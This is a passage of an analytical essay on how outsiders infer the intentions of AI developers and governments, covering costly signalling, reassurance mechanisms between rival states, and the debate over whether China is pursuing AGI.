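# Why the intentions of AI-developing countries and companies are hard to know, and what that means for governance

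## The developers of advanced AI and what outsiders want to know about their aims

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American and Chinese governments regulate these companies, buy from them and compete with each other partly through them. Several of the companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Some expect to go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. If they are even roughly right about what they are building, their plans for it matter a great deal. Citizens, legislators, rival companies and rival governments mostly have to infer those plans from the outside.

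It is hard to get a clear picture of developers' aims from their public statements. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the American developer he runs, had delayed training its next model. He warned of serious risks and argued that the industry must slow down, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Later that day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies acknowledge they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

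Outsiders interpret such statements in opposite ways. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules aimed only at the richest laboratories let those laboratories write the rules and keep competitors out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets Amodei as admitting that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to move the industry towards better safety practice, and considers this a poor trade-off. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected reactions after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted his own warning about superintelligence on 22 November. The statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the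 people who control the software.

A company can consistently warn about a technology while building it. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reasons that abstaining would leave AI to authoritarian powers and that rushing would be reckless, so a careful company should build at a measured pace. A company that believed this would warn, promise and build. A company that cared only about its market share might do the same, and publish much the same essay, because caution has commercial uses. Amodei himself writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

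### The main actors in December 2026

- The United States government controls exports of advanced chips to China and sponsors the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies.
- The Chinese government supports and regulates the country's AI industry; analysts dispute whether it is seeking AGI.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is now a for-profit company under a nonprofit's control.
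- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as a company founded to make AI safer and has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026.
- Google develops the Gemini models and, by Freedom Bunker's count, released four of the Gemini 4 generation between mid-October and 18 November.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, does its most ambitious AI work in a division named Superintelligence Labs, which Wang runs.
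- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models.
- DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is known for models that anyone can download and run.
- Other Chinese developers include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Because the gaps are so short, each actor has an urgent interest in the others' plans.

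### Intention, capability, incentive and announced policy

An actor's intention is what it plans or is disposed to do with advanced AI, including what it would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Its capability is what it is able to do, its incentives are what would benefit it, and its announced policy is what it has told the public it will do. Outsiders can often estimate capability, reason about incentives and read the policy. They have to infer the intention, which gets difficult when the other three suggest different intentions.

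Anthropic, for example, had planned to begin pre-training its next model (the longest and most expensive stage of building one) in November. It has announced that it will wait at least six weeks, until January, while it improves security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers want). It also says it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on more capable successors.

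Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It had just raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and new shareholders generally want growth. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is asking Congress for a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and a law that bound every frontier company would mean Anthropic didn't have to slow down alone.

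Even an outsider who knew Anthropic's capability, incentives and policy exactly could only guess what the company will do in January if its security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released something better. Amodei says he would extend the delay, but according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay is still a sacrifice for the company, so it may count as what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a costly signal.

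### Aim, use and willingness to stop

People who ask what a developer "really wants" may be asking whether it aims to build AGI or superintelligence, how it would use such a system, or whether it would stop if others stopped. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a government might pursue superintelligence but intend to use it only for medicine, and a company might refuse to slow down even though it has no interest in superintelligence.

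OpenAI is fairly explicit that it wants smarter systems, but how capable it would let them become is uncertain. It would place limits on superintelligence relative to people and relax them as confidence in safety grows. This position doesn't commit OpenAI to building the most powerful system possible or to staying below superintelligence.

Developers' statements about how advanced AI will be used tend to be broad. In *built for broad benefit*, OpenAI promises to spread power widely rather than concentrate it among a few companies, governments or individuals. Amodei has been more specific on some points, and less reassuring. He said in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

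For states, the most important question is whether a government would decline to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI even if it could. Beliefs about this can be dangerous whether or not they are true. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. But Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders act on what they expect of the technology, so the fear that a rival is close to such a strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike is infeasible.

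AI developers have said little of substance in public about their willingness to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Neither condition depends on what competitors do, so a company could hold to both and still carry on after every rival had halted. Amodei comes closest to a reciprocal offer when he asks for laws that bind all frontier developers and for coordination with China, but he would keep the export controls on chips, and he wants development to slow down rather than stop.

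Arguments about AI races often slide between these matters. Amodei's first reason against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a belief about how somebody else would use AI, and it serves here as a reason for not stopping oneself. If the belief were mistaken, or if the other side could show restraint in a way that others trusted, the case against stopping would lose one of its main supports. (Amodei has others, including the benefits of AI.)

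### Five sources of opacity

Opacity, the condition in which outsiders cannot reliably tell an actor's intentions, has several causes. The most familiar is secrecy. Companies hide models and results from competitors and thieves. Governments also have military reasons for secrecy. Mueller lists hiding AGI facilities among the ways a state could protect itself from attack. Secrecy also limits what developers know about each other. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

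Ambiguous terms also make intentions hard to know, even when nobody is hiding anything. The collection by Kreps and colleagues has no common definition of AGI, and each contributor uses their own. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so Common Dreams had to explain that Wang meant a machine that outthinks everyone. An American promise to lead the world in super intelligence could therefore describe a plan to build such a machine or a plan to sell a lot of software.

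A dispute in November concerned wording of this kind. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that on 25 November Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". The two remarks are compatible if letting a machine make a medical decision is not a surrender, but critics think it is the beginning of one. Amodei did not address his earlier remarks in the reply, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

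Some organisations are too divided to have a single intention. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's summary of it, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, reports that some of these insiders think the companies can fix the problems, while others want training to halt. A day later, Mills described a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has repeatedly advocated human control. Anonymous sources cannot establish how common either view is, but their accounts are enough to cast doubt on whether Anthropic has a single intention.

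Governments are even more divided. In September, the same month that the White House reached an accord with the companies, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. A new Democratic majority is about to arrive in Congress. CSET points out that the companies' motives may also diverge from those of the country where they are headquartered.

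Intentions also change, and OpenAI is the standard example. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that its founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought it was the most trustworthy structure for building AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends nonprofit control of the company, quotes Altman saying in 2017 that he never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. It also quotes Brockman as saying, "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI later came to see wide release as the best way to make AI safe, and it now has a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit, though it says the nonprofit will keep control. Even if the 2017 statements were sincere, they are a poor guide to the company in 2026.

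The last source of uncertainty is the hardest to remedy because some actors do not yet know what they would do, and leaks or inspections cannot reveal a decision that nobody has made. Altman says that how much smarter than people AI should become is "a very deep question" for society to decide. Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he does not propose values for those thresholds. A government without AGI may never have had to decide how it would use it.

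### What different outsiders can see

Access to the evidence is very uneven. Citizens read essays, interviews and press reports. Investors get somewhat more, because a company that sells shares must make formal disclosures and faces legal penalties if they are misleading. Anthropic wrote in its listing documents that each new version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next. Investors can compare this with Amodei's warnings about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, although he objects to doing this without human involvement.

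Legislators can summon witnesses, but they often rely on news reports to learn whom to summon. After the November report on staff fears, Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Regulators with the right legal powers can demand documents, and officials can sometimes influence the plans they are examining. OpenAI, for example, kept its nonprofit in control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic has also begun to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access close to an employee's, but they see only one company.

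A rival government's spies may obtain internal plans that citizens and regulators in the developer's own country have never read. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, partly to make theft harder. Intelligence services seldom publish what they find, so what they learn does little to reduce anyone else's uncertainty. They may also steal one faction's memorandum and mistake it for the plan of the whole state, an error that someone relying on newspapers could hardly make.

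## The theory of when a signal reveals an intention

An actor that wants outsiders to know its plans can describe them, but an actor with different plans may give the same description. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in connection with war, and the usual starting point is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight when a settlement would spare both sides the costs of war. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning a territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10. The state can expect 70 from a war (80 less the cost of fighting), and its weaker opponent can expect 10. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than a war.

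Fearon gives two reasons why governments may fight even when a deal would suit both sides. First, they have private information about their capabilities and their resolve (how willing they are to fight), and they have an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak state gains if others think it is strong, so others discount what even strong states say about themselves. Second, governments may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. If one side will later have reason to break it, the deal can fail even though it suits both sides now and both are completely honest about their current plans.

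*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both parts to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. In an ordinary crisis a government has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight, but a government with a large lead in AI would have an incentive to play down what it might do with that lead. Its rivals would know this, so they would discount even sincere reassurances.

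### Cheap talk and four costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. Actors who want the same thing can communicate well enough this way. But when a speaker might gain from lying, honest and dishonest speakers sound alike, and the honest ones can stand out only by accepting a loss that the others would refuse.

Fearon (1997) described two such costs. A government ties its hands when it does something, such as making a public pledge, that costs it nothing if it keeps its word but a lot if it doesn't. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities, so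 Quek added installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies all four to AI and is the source of the examples in the table.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
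| Sunk costs | At once | None | Testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a series | None | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers part of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. The cost of building the base is sunk, but the United States also has to guard and maintain it for as long as it stays open. The example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build, but a government that goes to war recovers part of the expense because it loses fewer people. A threat from a government with shelters is therefore more believable. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility even when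 they were low, while the other three kinds of cost helped only when they were high.

Most real signals combine more than one kind of cost, as Anthropic's delay of its next model does. The weeks already lost are a sunk cost, the weeks to come are installment costs, and the public announcement ties the company's hands a little. CSET classed Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude, until another company had released a similar product, as an installment cost. Quek points out that a sender may stop incurring installment costs. It may therefore need a pledge or some other way of tying its hands to convince others that it will continue.

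The examples in the table mostly show that a sender takes safety seriously. They would tell a rival government much less about how the sender intends to use a powerful system, because a state that planned to dominate others would also want models it had tested and could interpret.

### How far a signal should move an outsider

A signal carries information to the extent that one type of actor sends it more often than another. ("Type" is the term in signalling models for the hidden characteristic that outsiders want to infer, here whether a state is restrained or aggressive.) Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of "restrained" before the signal, *r* the share of restrained states that would send it and *a* the share of aggressive states that would. After seeing the signal, an outsider should put the probability at

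*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

Suppose 200 states have a lead in AI, 100 of them restrained and 100 aggressive. An outsider who knows only this would give any one of them a 50% chance of being restrained. Now 95 of the restrained states and 90 of the aggressive ones declare that they will never use AI to threaten another country's survival. Of the 185 states that make the declaration, 95 are restrained, or about 51%, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it about whether a state is restrained.

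Silence would be more informative. Only 5 restrained states and 10 aggressive ones decline to make the declaration, so a state that declines has a one-in-three chance of being restrained. This is a good reason to track official statements even if one doesn't believe them.

Suppose next that 80 of the restrained states and 20 of the aggressive ones do something harder, such as opening their largest data centres to foreign inspectors. An outsider who sees a state do this should raise the probability that it is restrained to 80%. But the outsider needs to know how the state will behave once it has the power, which may be years away. If one restrained government in four loses office or changes its mind before then, and no aggressive government reforms, only 60 of the 100 states that admitted inspectors will still be restrained, so the probability falls to 60%. Better evidence about the present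 can only partly solve this, because even proof that today's government is restrained would leave the probability at 75%.

All these numbers are invented, and real outsiders have to invent theirs too, because nobody has observed 200 states on the verge of superintelligence. An outsider who thinks that 60 of the 100 aggressive states would admit the inspectors as a bluff will end up at 57% after seeing the same act that led another outsider to 80%, and neither has reasoned badly.

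People also differ in which signals they notice. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) argues that political leaders interpret adversaries through their own theories and needs, and sometimes ignore costly signals in favour of more vivid and personal information. Intelligence agencies typically concentrate on the adversary's military inventory. A government could therefore send a costly signal that the other country's president misses because he or she is focused on other information.

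### Why an aggressive state would pay the same price

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the means. This restraint concerns how the United States uses AI, and is compatible with developing it at full speed. The fear is that AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to get its way in every important contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI can provide such an advantage but, like Mueller, they worry that a frightened rival might start a preventive war anyway.

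Sunk costs are a poor way to calm such a rival. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to a restrained United States, because a preventive war would leave it 10 worse off. An aggressive United States would avoid the same war and could also dominate its rival later, so peace is worth 100 to it. A restrained government will spend up to 10 on a signal that buys peace, but an aggressive one will match it, so the rival can't tell which it faces. A signal that costs more than 10 is even worse, because only the aggressive government would be willing to send it. Patell and Guest prove the general result in a small game-theoretic model and show that installment costs fail in the same way.

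Sinking costs, or spending resources that can't be recovered, works better for threats than for reassurance. A state that cares a great deal about a disputed territory will usually spend more to show it than a state that cares little, so the spending is informative. But an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from convincing others that it is peaceful, so spending on reassurance is weaker evidence of a state's intentions.

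Patell and Guest trace much of the difficulty to what they call the power-shift problem. A country sending a signal today needs trading partners and has to consider what others might do to it. AI might make that country so much richer and stronger that a penalty that seems enormous now would seem trivial. Its earlier good behaviour may show only that it had less freedom to behave badly.

The same problem weakens promises. In the model, a promise holds back an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 90 in the example above. The usual penalty is the anger of audiences at home and abroad, and at least one survey experiment suggests this anger can make assurances more credible. But American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seems to benefit, and foreign governments could do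 little to punish a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since a country might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself.

If the penalty for breaking the promise were large enough, restrained and aggressive governments would both make the promise and keep it. The rival would be safe but would still not know which kind of government it faced. A governance measure can therefore protect outsiders without making anyone's intentions clearer. In the model's one exception, an aggressive government is so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than hold its advantage unused. Such a government would refuse a sufficiently binding promise, and the refusal would reveal that it was aggressive.

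The one-in-four chance of a change in government, which lowered the estimate from 80% to 60%, is an example of the type-shift problem. Most signalling models assume that a state's type is fixed, but a rival may suspect that the prospect of dominance will make a government more aggressive. Patell and Guest derive that, in this case, the rival holds off from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than what the rival would lose by fighting divided by what it would lose by being dominated.

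The same test applies to the total risk of facing an aggressive state. If war would be 30% as bad for the rival as being dominated, the rival can tolerate a risk of up to 30%. In the example of the 200 states, the declaration leaves a risk of 49%, so the rival attacks. The inspections lower the risk to 20%, so it waits. But if the rival also allows for a change of government, the risk is 40%, and it attacks despite the inspections.

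### Escrow, foreclosure and other ways to bind a state

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could start by combining several weak measures. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the first use of force.

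Such laws would need careful drafting. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes could also backfire if rivals took it as a sign that such weapons were coming.

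Patell and Guest also consider an escrow, which is a reducible cost. The United States would hand assets to a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. In principle, it could increase the deposit until losing it would outweigh any gain from domination. However, if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. The United States could avoid this problem by keeping a large stock of AI chips in another country indefinitely. American users could run the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips after an attack.

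Setting the size of the deposit is harder. A sum that Congress would accept today might be too small to matter to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest speculate about depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful. A country strong enough to defeat its rival might also take the deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the rival and the depository at the same time.

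A foreclosure guarantee would make an attack very difficult or impossible. For instance, the United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked the most threatening capabilities, or that the systems would refuse to use those capabilities for an attack even if ordered to. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would not need to know American intentions.

Nobody currently knows how to give such a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would have to check the models it knew about and also make sure there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a model that refused every military request could help with ordinary research that led to a new weapon, and the weapon would work without the model.

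A system with the guarantee might help build a successor without it. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that each system would have to pass on to its successor, but this would mean building AI whose goals people could not easily change. Many safety researchers want people to be able to change those goals in case developers get them wrong.

Their remaining proposals include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and a mechanism that would disable important American assets if the United States struck first. Both depend on a machine to determine who started a war, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Patell and Guest think a narrower rule might be easier to enforce. For example, a missile that disables itself in a certain country's airspace only needs to detect its location. They concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic of these measures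 today, and they aren't sure it should.

### A rival with doubts of its own

A rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that a real government might doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to use it against them. The rival that put the risk of an aggressive United States at 40% and could tolerate 30% might see only an even chance that the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage. Its overall risk is then 20%, so it waits, even though its opinion of American intentions has not changed. A rival that expected to catch up in a few years would also need reassurance only for those years.

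This is the most hopeful part of the paper, but it relies on doubts about whether AI would give a decisive advantage, and those doubts may not last. If AI kept improving and such an advantage came to look likely, the same 40% suspicion would be enough for war, and reassurance would become harder just when the danger was greatest. The formal model also includes only one leading state and one rival, which can only attack or wait. Patell and Guest leave mutual reassurance between several AI powers to future research.

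Rivals may also misjudge who is sending a signal. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Observers in Beijing may therefore see a product launch in California as American government policy, whatever the company intended.

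### Signals from companies, and what AI does to them

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, doubts that anyone can detect a company's intentions directly, since sincere and insincere companies can publish the same ethical principles. Even when the employees who write the principles are sincere, the principles are a poor guide to what the company will do if nothing inside or outside the company holds it to them.

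Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow or unfit gazelle would struggle to do. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. For an AI company that promises to share its technology, publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is like the gazelle's leap, because the company cannot publish them without sharing the model, though it could still keep the next model to itself. A published set of principles is easier to fake, like the frog's colours, and an independent audit is somewhere in between, depending on what the auditors can see.

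A signal that is easy to fake can still be informative if sending it requires a sacrifice, as in the models of war. But Rosenstock warns that the signals requiring the largest sacrifices may be incompatible with staying competitive. Once regulators or investors reward a good score on a safety measure, companies work on the score, and it stops reflecting the safety it used to measure. Companies can also mislead with true statements, for instance by publicising a good result on one test and leaving out poor results on related ones. Outsiders are harder to fool if they draw on several kinds of evidence.

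AI is making some signals easier to fake. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) uses the term "mental proof" for an observable act people perform to show something about their own minds. A detailed apology is convincing partly because the writer must have thought about the harm, and it is much less convincing if a chatbot wrote it. A careful safety plan used to be convincing for a similar reason, since a company that hadn't considered how its models might fail would have struggled to write one. Such a company can now ask a model to draft the plan, and the leading developers have the best models for doing so.

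How much a signal still reveals depends on how AI changes the effort needed to produce it. If a careless company can now produce the same plan as a careful one with the same effort, outsiders can't tell from the plan which company is careful. If AI halves the effort for both, Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the plan to still reveal something, because the careful company still finds the work easier.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies the same reasoning to evaluating talent, where a good application used to require knowledge and effort. In experiments on hiring and start-up investment, giving applicants access to ChatGPT lowered evaluators' accuracy by 4 to 9%. But accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because ChatGPT removed differences in fluency that had little to do with ability.

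For AI governance, the damage is probably limited to written evidence. A company can have a model draft its safety plan in a minute, but a six-week delay in training would still set the company back as much as before. Military signals may become less reliable for a different reason. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that President Kennedy's main question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. As armed forces automate more of their decisions, an adversary may mistake a software fault for a deliberate threat.

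### Whether states can infer each other's motives at all

Some scholars of international relations think governments can learn little from any of these signals. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be certain of another's intentions and that, with no higher authority to protect it, a sensible state prepares for the worst and seeks as much power as it can get. Sebastian Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014–15) reviews the evidence a government might use, including a rival's ideology, form of government, arms policy and past actions. He concludes that none of it supports a confident judgement about what the rival wants now, still less what it will want later.

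Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think that states can learn something about each other's motives and should act on what they learn. Glaser argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state that wants only security can show this by limiting weapons that are useful mainly for attack. It loses little by doing so, whereas an expansionist state would give up weapons it hoped to use. Kydd explains the end of the Cold War similarly in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions on arms and troops that an expansionist Soviet leader would have been unlikely to risk, and Western governments gradually came to trust him.

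Glaser's and Kydd's arguments are harder to apply to AI than to tanks or missiles. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that the low cost of converting them from civilian to military use makes it hard to infer a state's intentions from the models it develops and deploys. A government can scrap its offensive missiles and keep its defences, but it can't easily remove a general-purpose model's offensive uses and keep its defensive ones. Gorbachev was also giving up power, whereas a state that expects to gain power has an extra reason to look harmless in the meantime.

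The two camps disagree less about the evidence than they appear to. Glaser and Kydd don't claim that states can be certain of a rival's intentions, and Rosato could accept that a costly concession is some evidence of peaceful ones. They differ on how sure a state must be before it stops preparing for the worst. For Mearsheimer, a state that trusts the wrong rival risks its existence, so even a 20% chance of aggression is alarming. Glaser also considers the harm mistrust can do, because an arms race is expensive and may turn a peaceful rival into a hostile one.

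Under Patell and Guest's condition, whether a signal is enough depends largely on how bad a preventive war would be compared with being dominated. If war would be only 5% as bad, hardly any signal will be enough. If war would probably become nuclear, it might be nearly as bad as domination, and a government could rationally tolerate a rival it deeply distrusted. States deciding whether to slow AI development together may need less confidence still, because they can reverse a slowdown if they find out in time that the other side is cheating.

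## Government documents and speeches in China and the United States

People who want the United States to move fast on AI often point to China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI has described China as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. These warnings are much less persuasive if the Chinese government isn't trying to build AGI. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to reach AGI first, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. Their arguments about the government often rely on the same documents.

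China's Communist Party and government publish AI policy at several levels. The Politburo, a committee of the Party's most senior leaders, publishes short summaries of its meetings. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues longer plans, which ministries and local governments turn into funding programmes. Party newspapers then explain what the leaders meant. A phrase can change meaning from one level to the next, so outsiders have to decide which source to believe.

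### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces AGI through eight years of Chinese documents. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan listed general AI as a research topic and called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. In April 2025, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". This was a few months after DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many observers considered a real advance at the frontier.

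Local governments were more explicit. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province co-hosted a general AI competition with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to some winners who set up locally. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for using AI in science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

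The Jamestown Foundation accepts that much of this concerns applications, but it argues that spreading AI through the economy and doing frontier research support each other. The first brings growth and political legitimacy, while the second brings independence from foreign technology and might lead to AGI. This is a fair reply to the view that a government interested in factories can't also be interested in AGI, but it makes the claim of an AGI programme hard to test. If research on general models and installing models in factories both count as evidence of such a programme, it is difficult to imagine a document that would count against it.

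Some of the article's inferences are weakly supported. Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but the article treats his speech that year as presupposing an ambition to build it, and it finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in his 2025 remarks. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the article takes his words as a sign of what the Party thinks. Chinese military researchers similarly inferred the American government's intentions from a company's work when they reacted to AlphaGo.

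### One term, two translations

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of one Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", as opposed to *zhuanyong*, "specialised". The full term is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task where an older one might only recognise faces. A chatbot that drafts letters and writes code fits the second meaning even if it falls well short of the first.

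In spring 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI in the months after ChatGPT appeared, so the leaders must at least have discussed machines with human-level intelligence. The Skeptic thinks they may have had only chatbots in mind, and cites an opinion article published a couple of months later in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. The article referred to the meeting, explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages.

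Party media often clarify a major announcement in this way, so the article is good evidence for the modest translation in 2023, but weaker evidence for later years. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" commonly refers to machines with humanlike general intelligence, so people on both sides of the translation dispute can now cite the *People's Daily*.

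The Jamestown Foundation begins its case with a phrase from the 2017 plan that contains *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but later says that the policy of 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI. Both statements can be true only if the phrase in the plan meant something other than AGI. It may well have, because the phrase refers to "general artificial intelligence mathematical models", and in the Chinese, "general" could describe either the intelligence or the models. "Generalization" is also a common machine learning term for handling examples that a model has not seen before, which even narrow systems such as spam filters need to do.

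The evidence from June 2025 has a similar problem. China's industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" here plainly means not specific to one industry, but the article concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. The phrases it quotes from the AI+ plan don't contain the term for general AI either, and the article describes the capabilities in that plan as "AGI-adjacent".

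China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, encourages researchers to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term specialists still translate differently. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute translates it as "artificial general intelligence". In the same collection, the writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and explains that "general" refers to the tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise a human-like intelligence.

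A more precise translation would not settle the dispute, because an official who wrote "general-purpose AI" might still hope it leads to AGI, while another might write "AGI" only to get funding for a fashionable topic. The ambiguity may also help Beijing encourage researchers who hope to build AGI without promising that AGI will arrive, although nothing in the documents proves that anyone chose the term for this reason.

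### The case that applications come first

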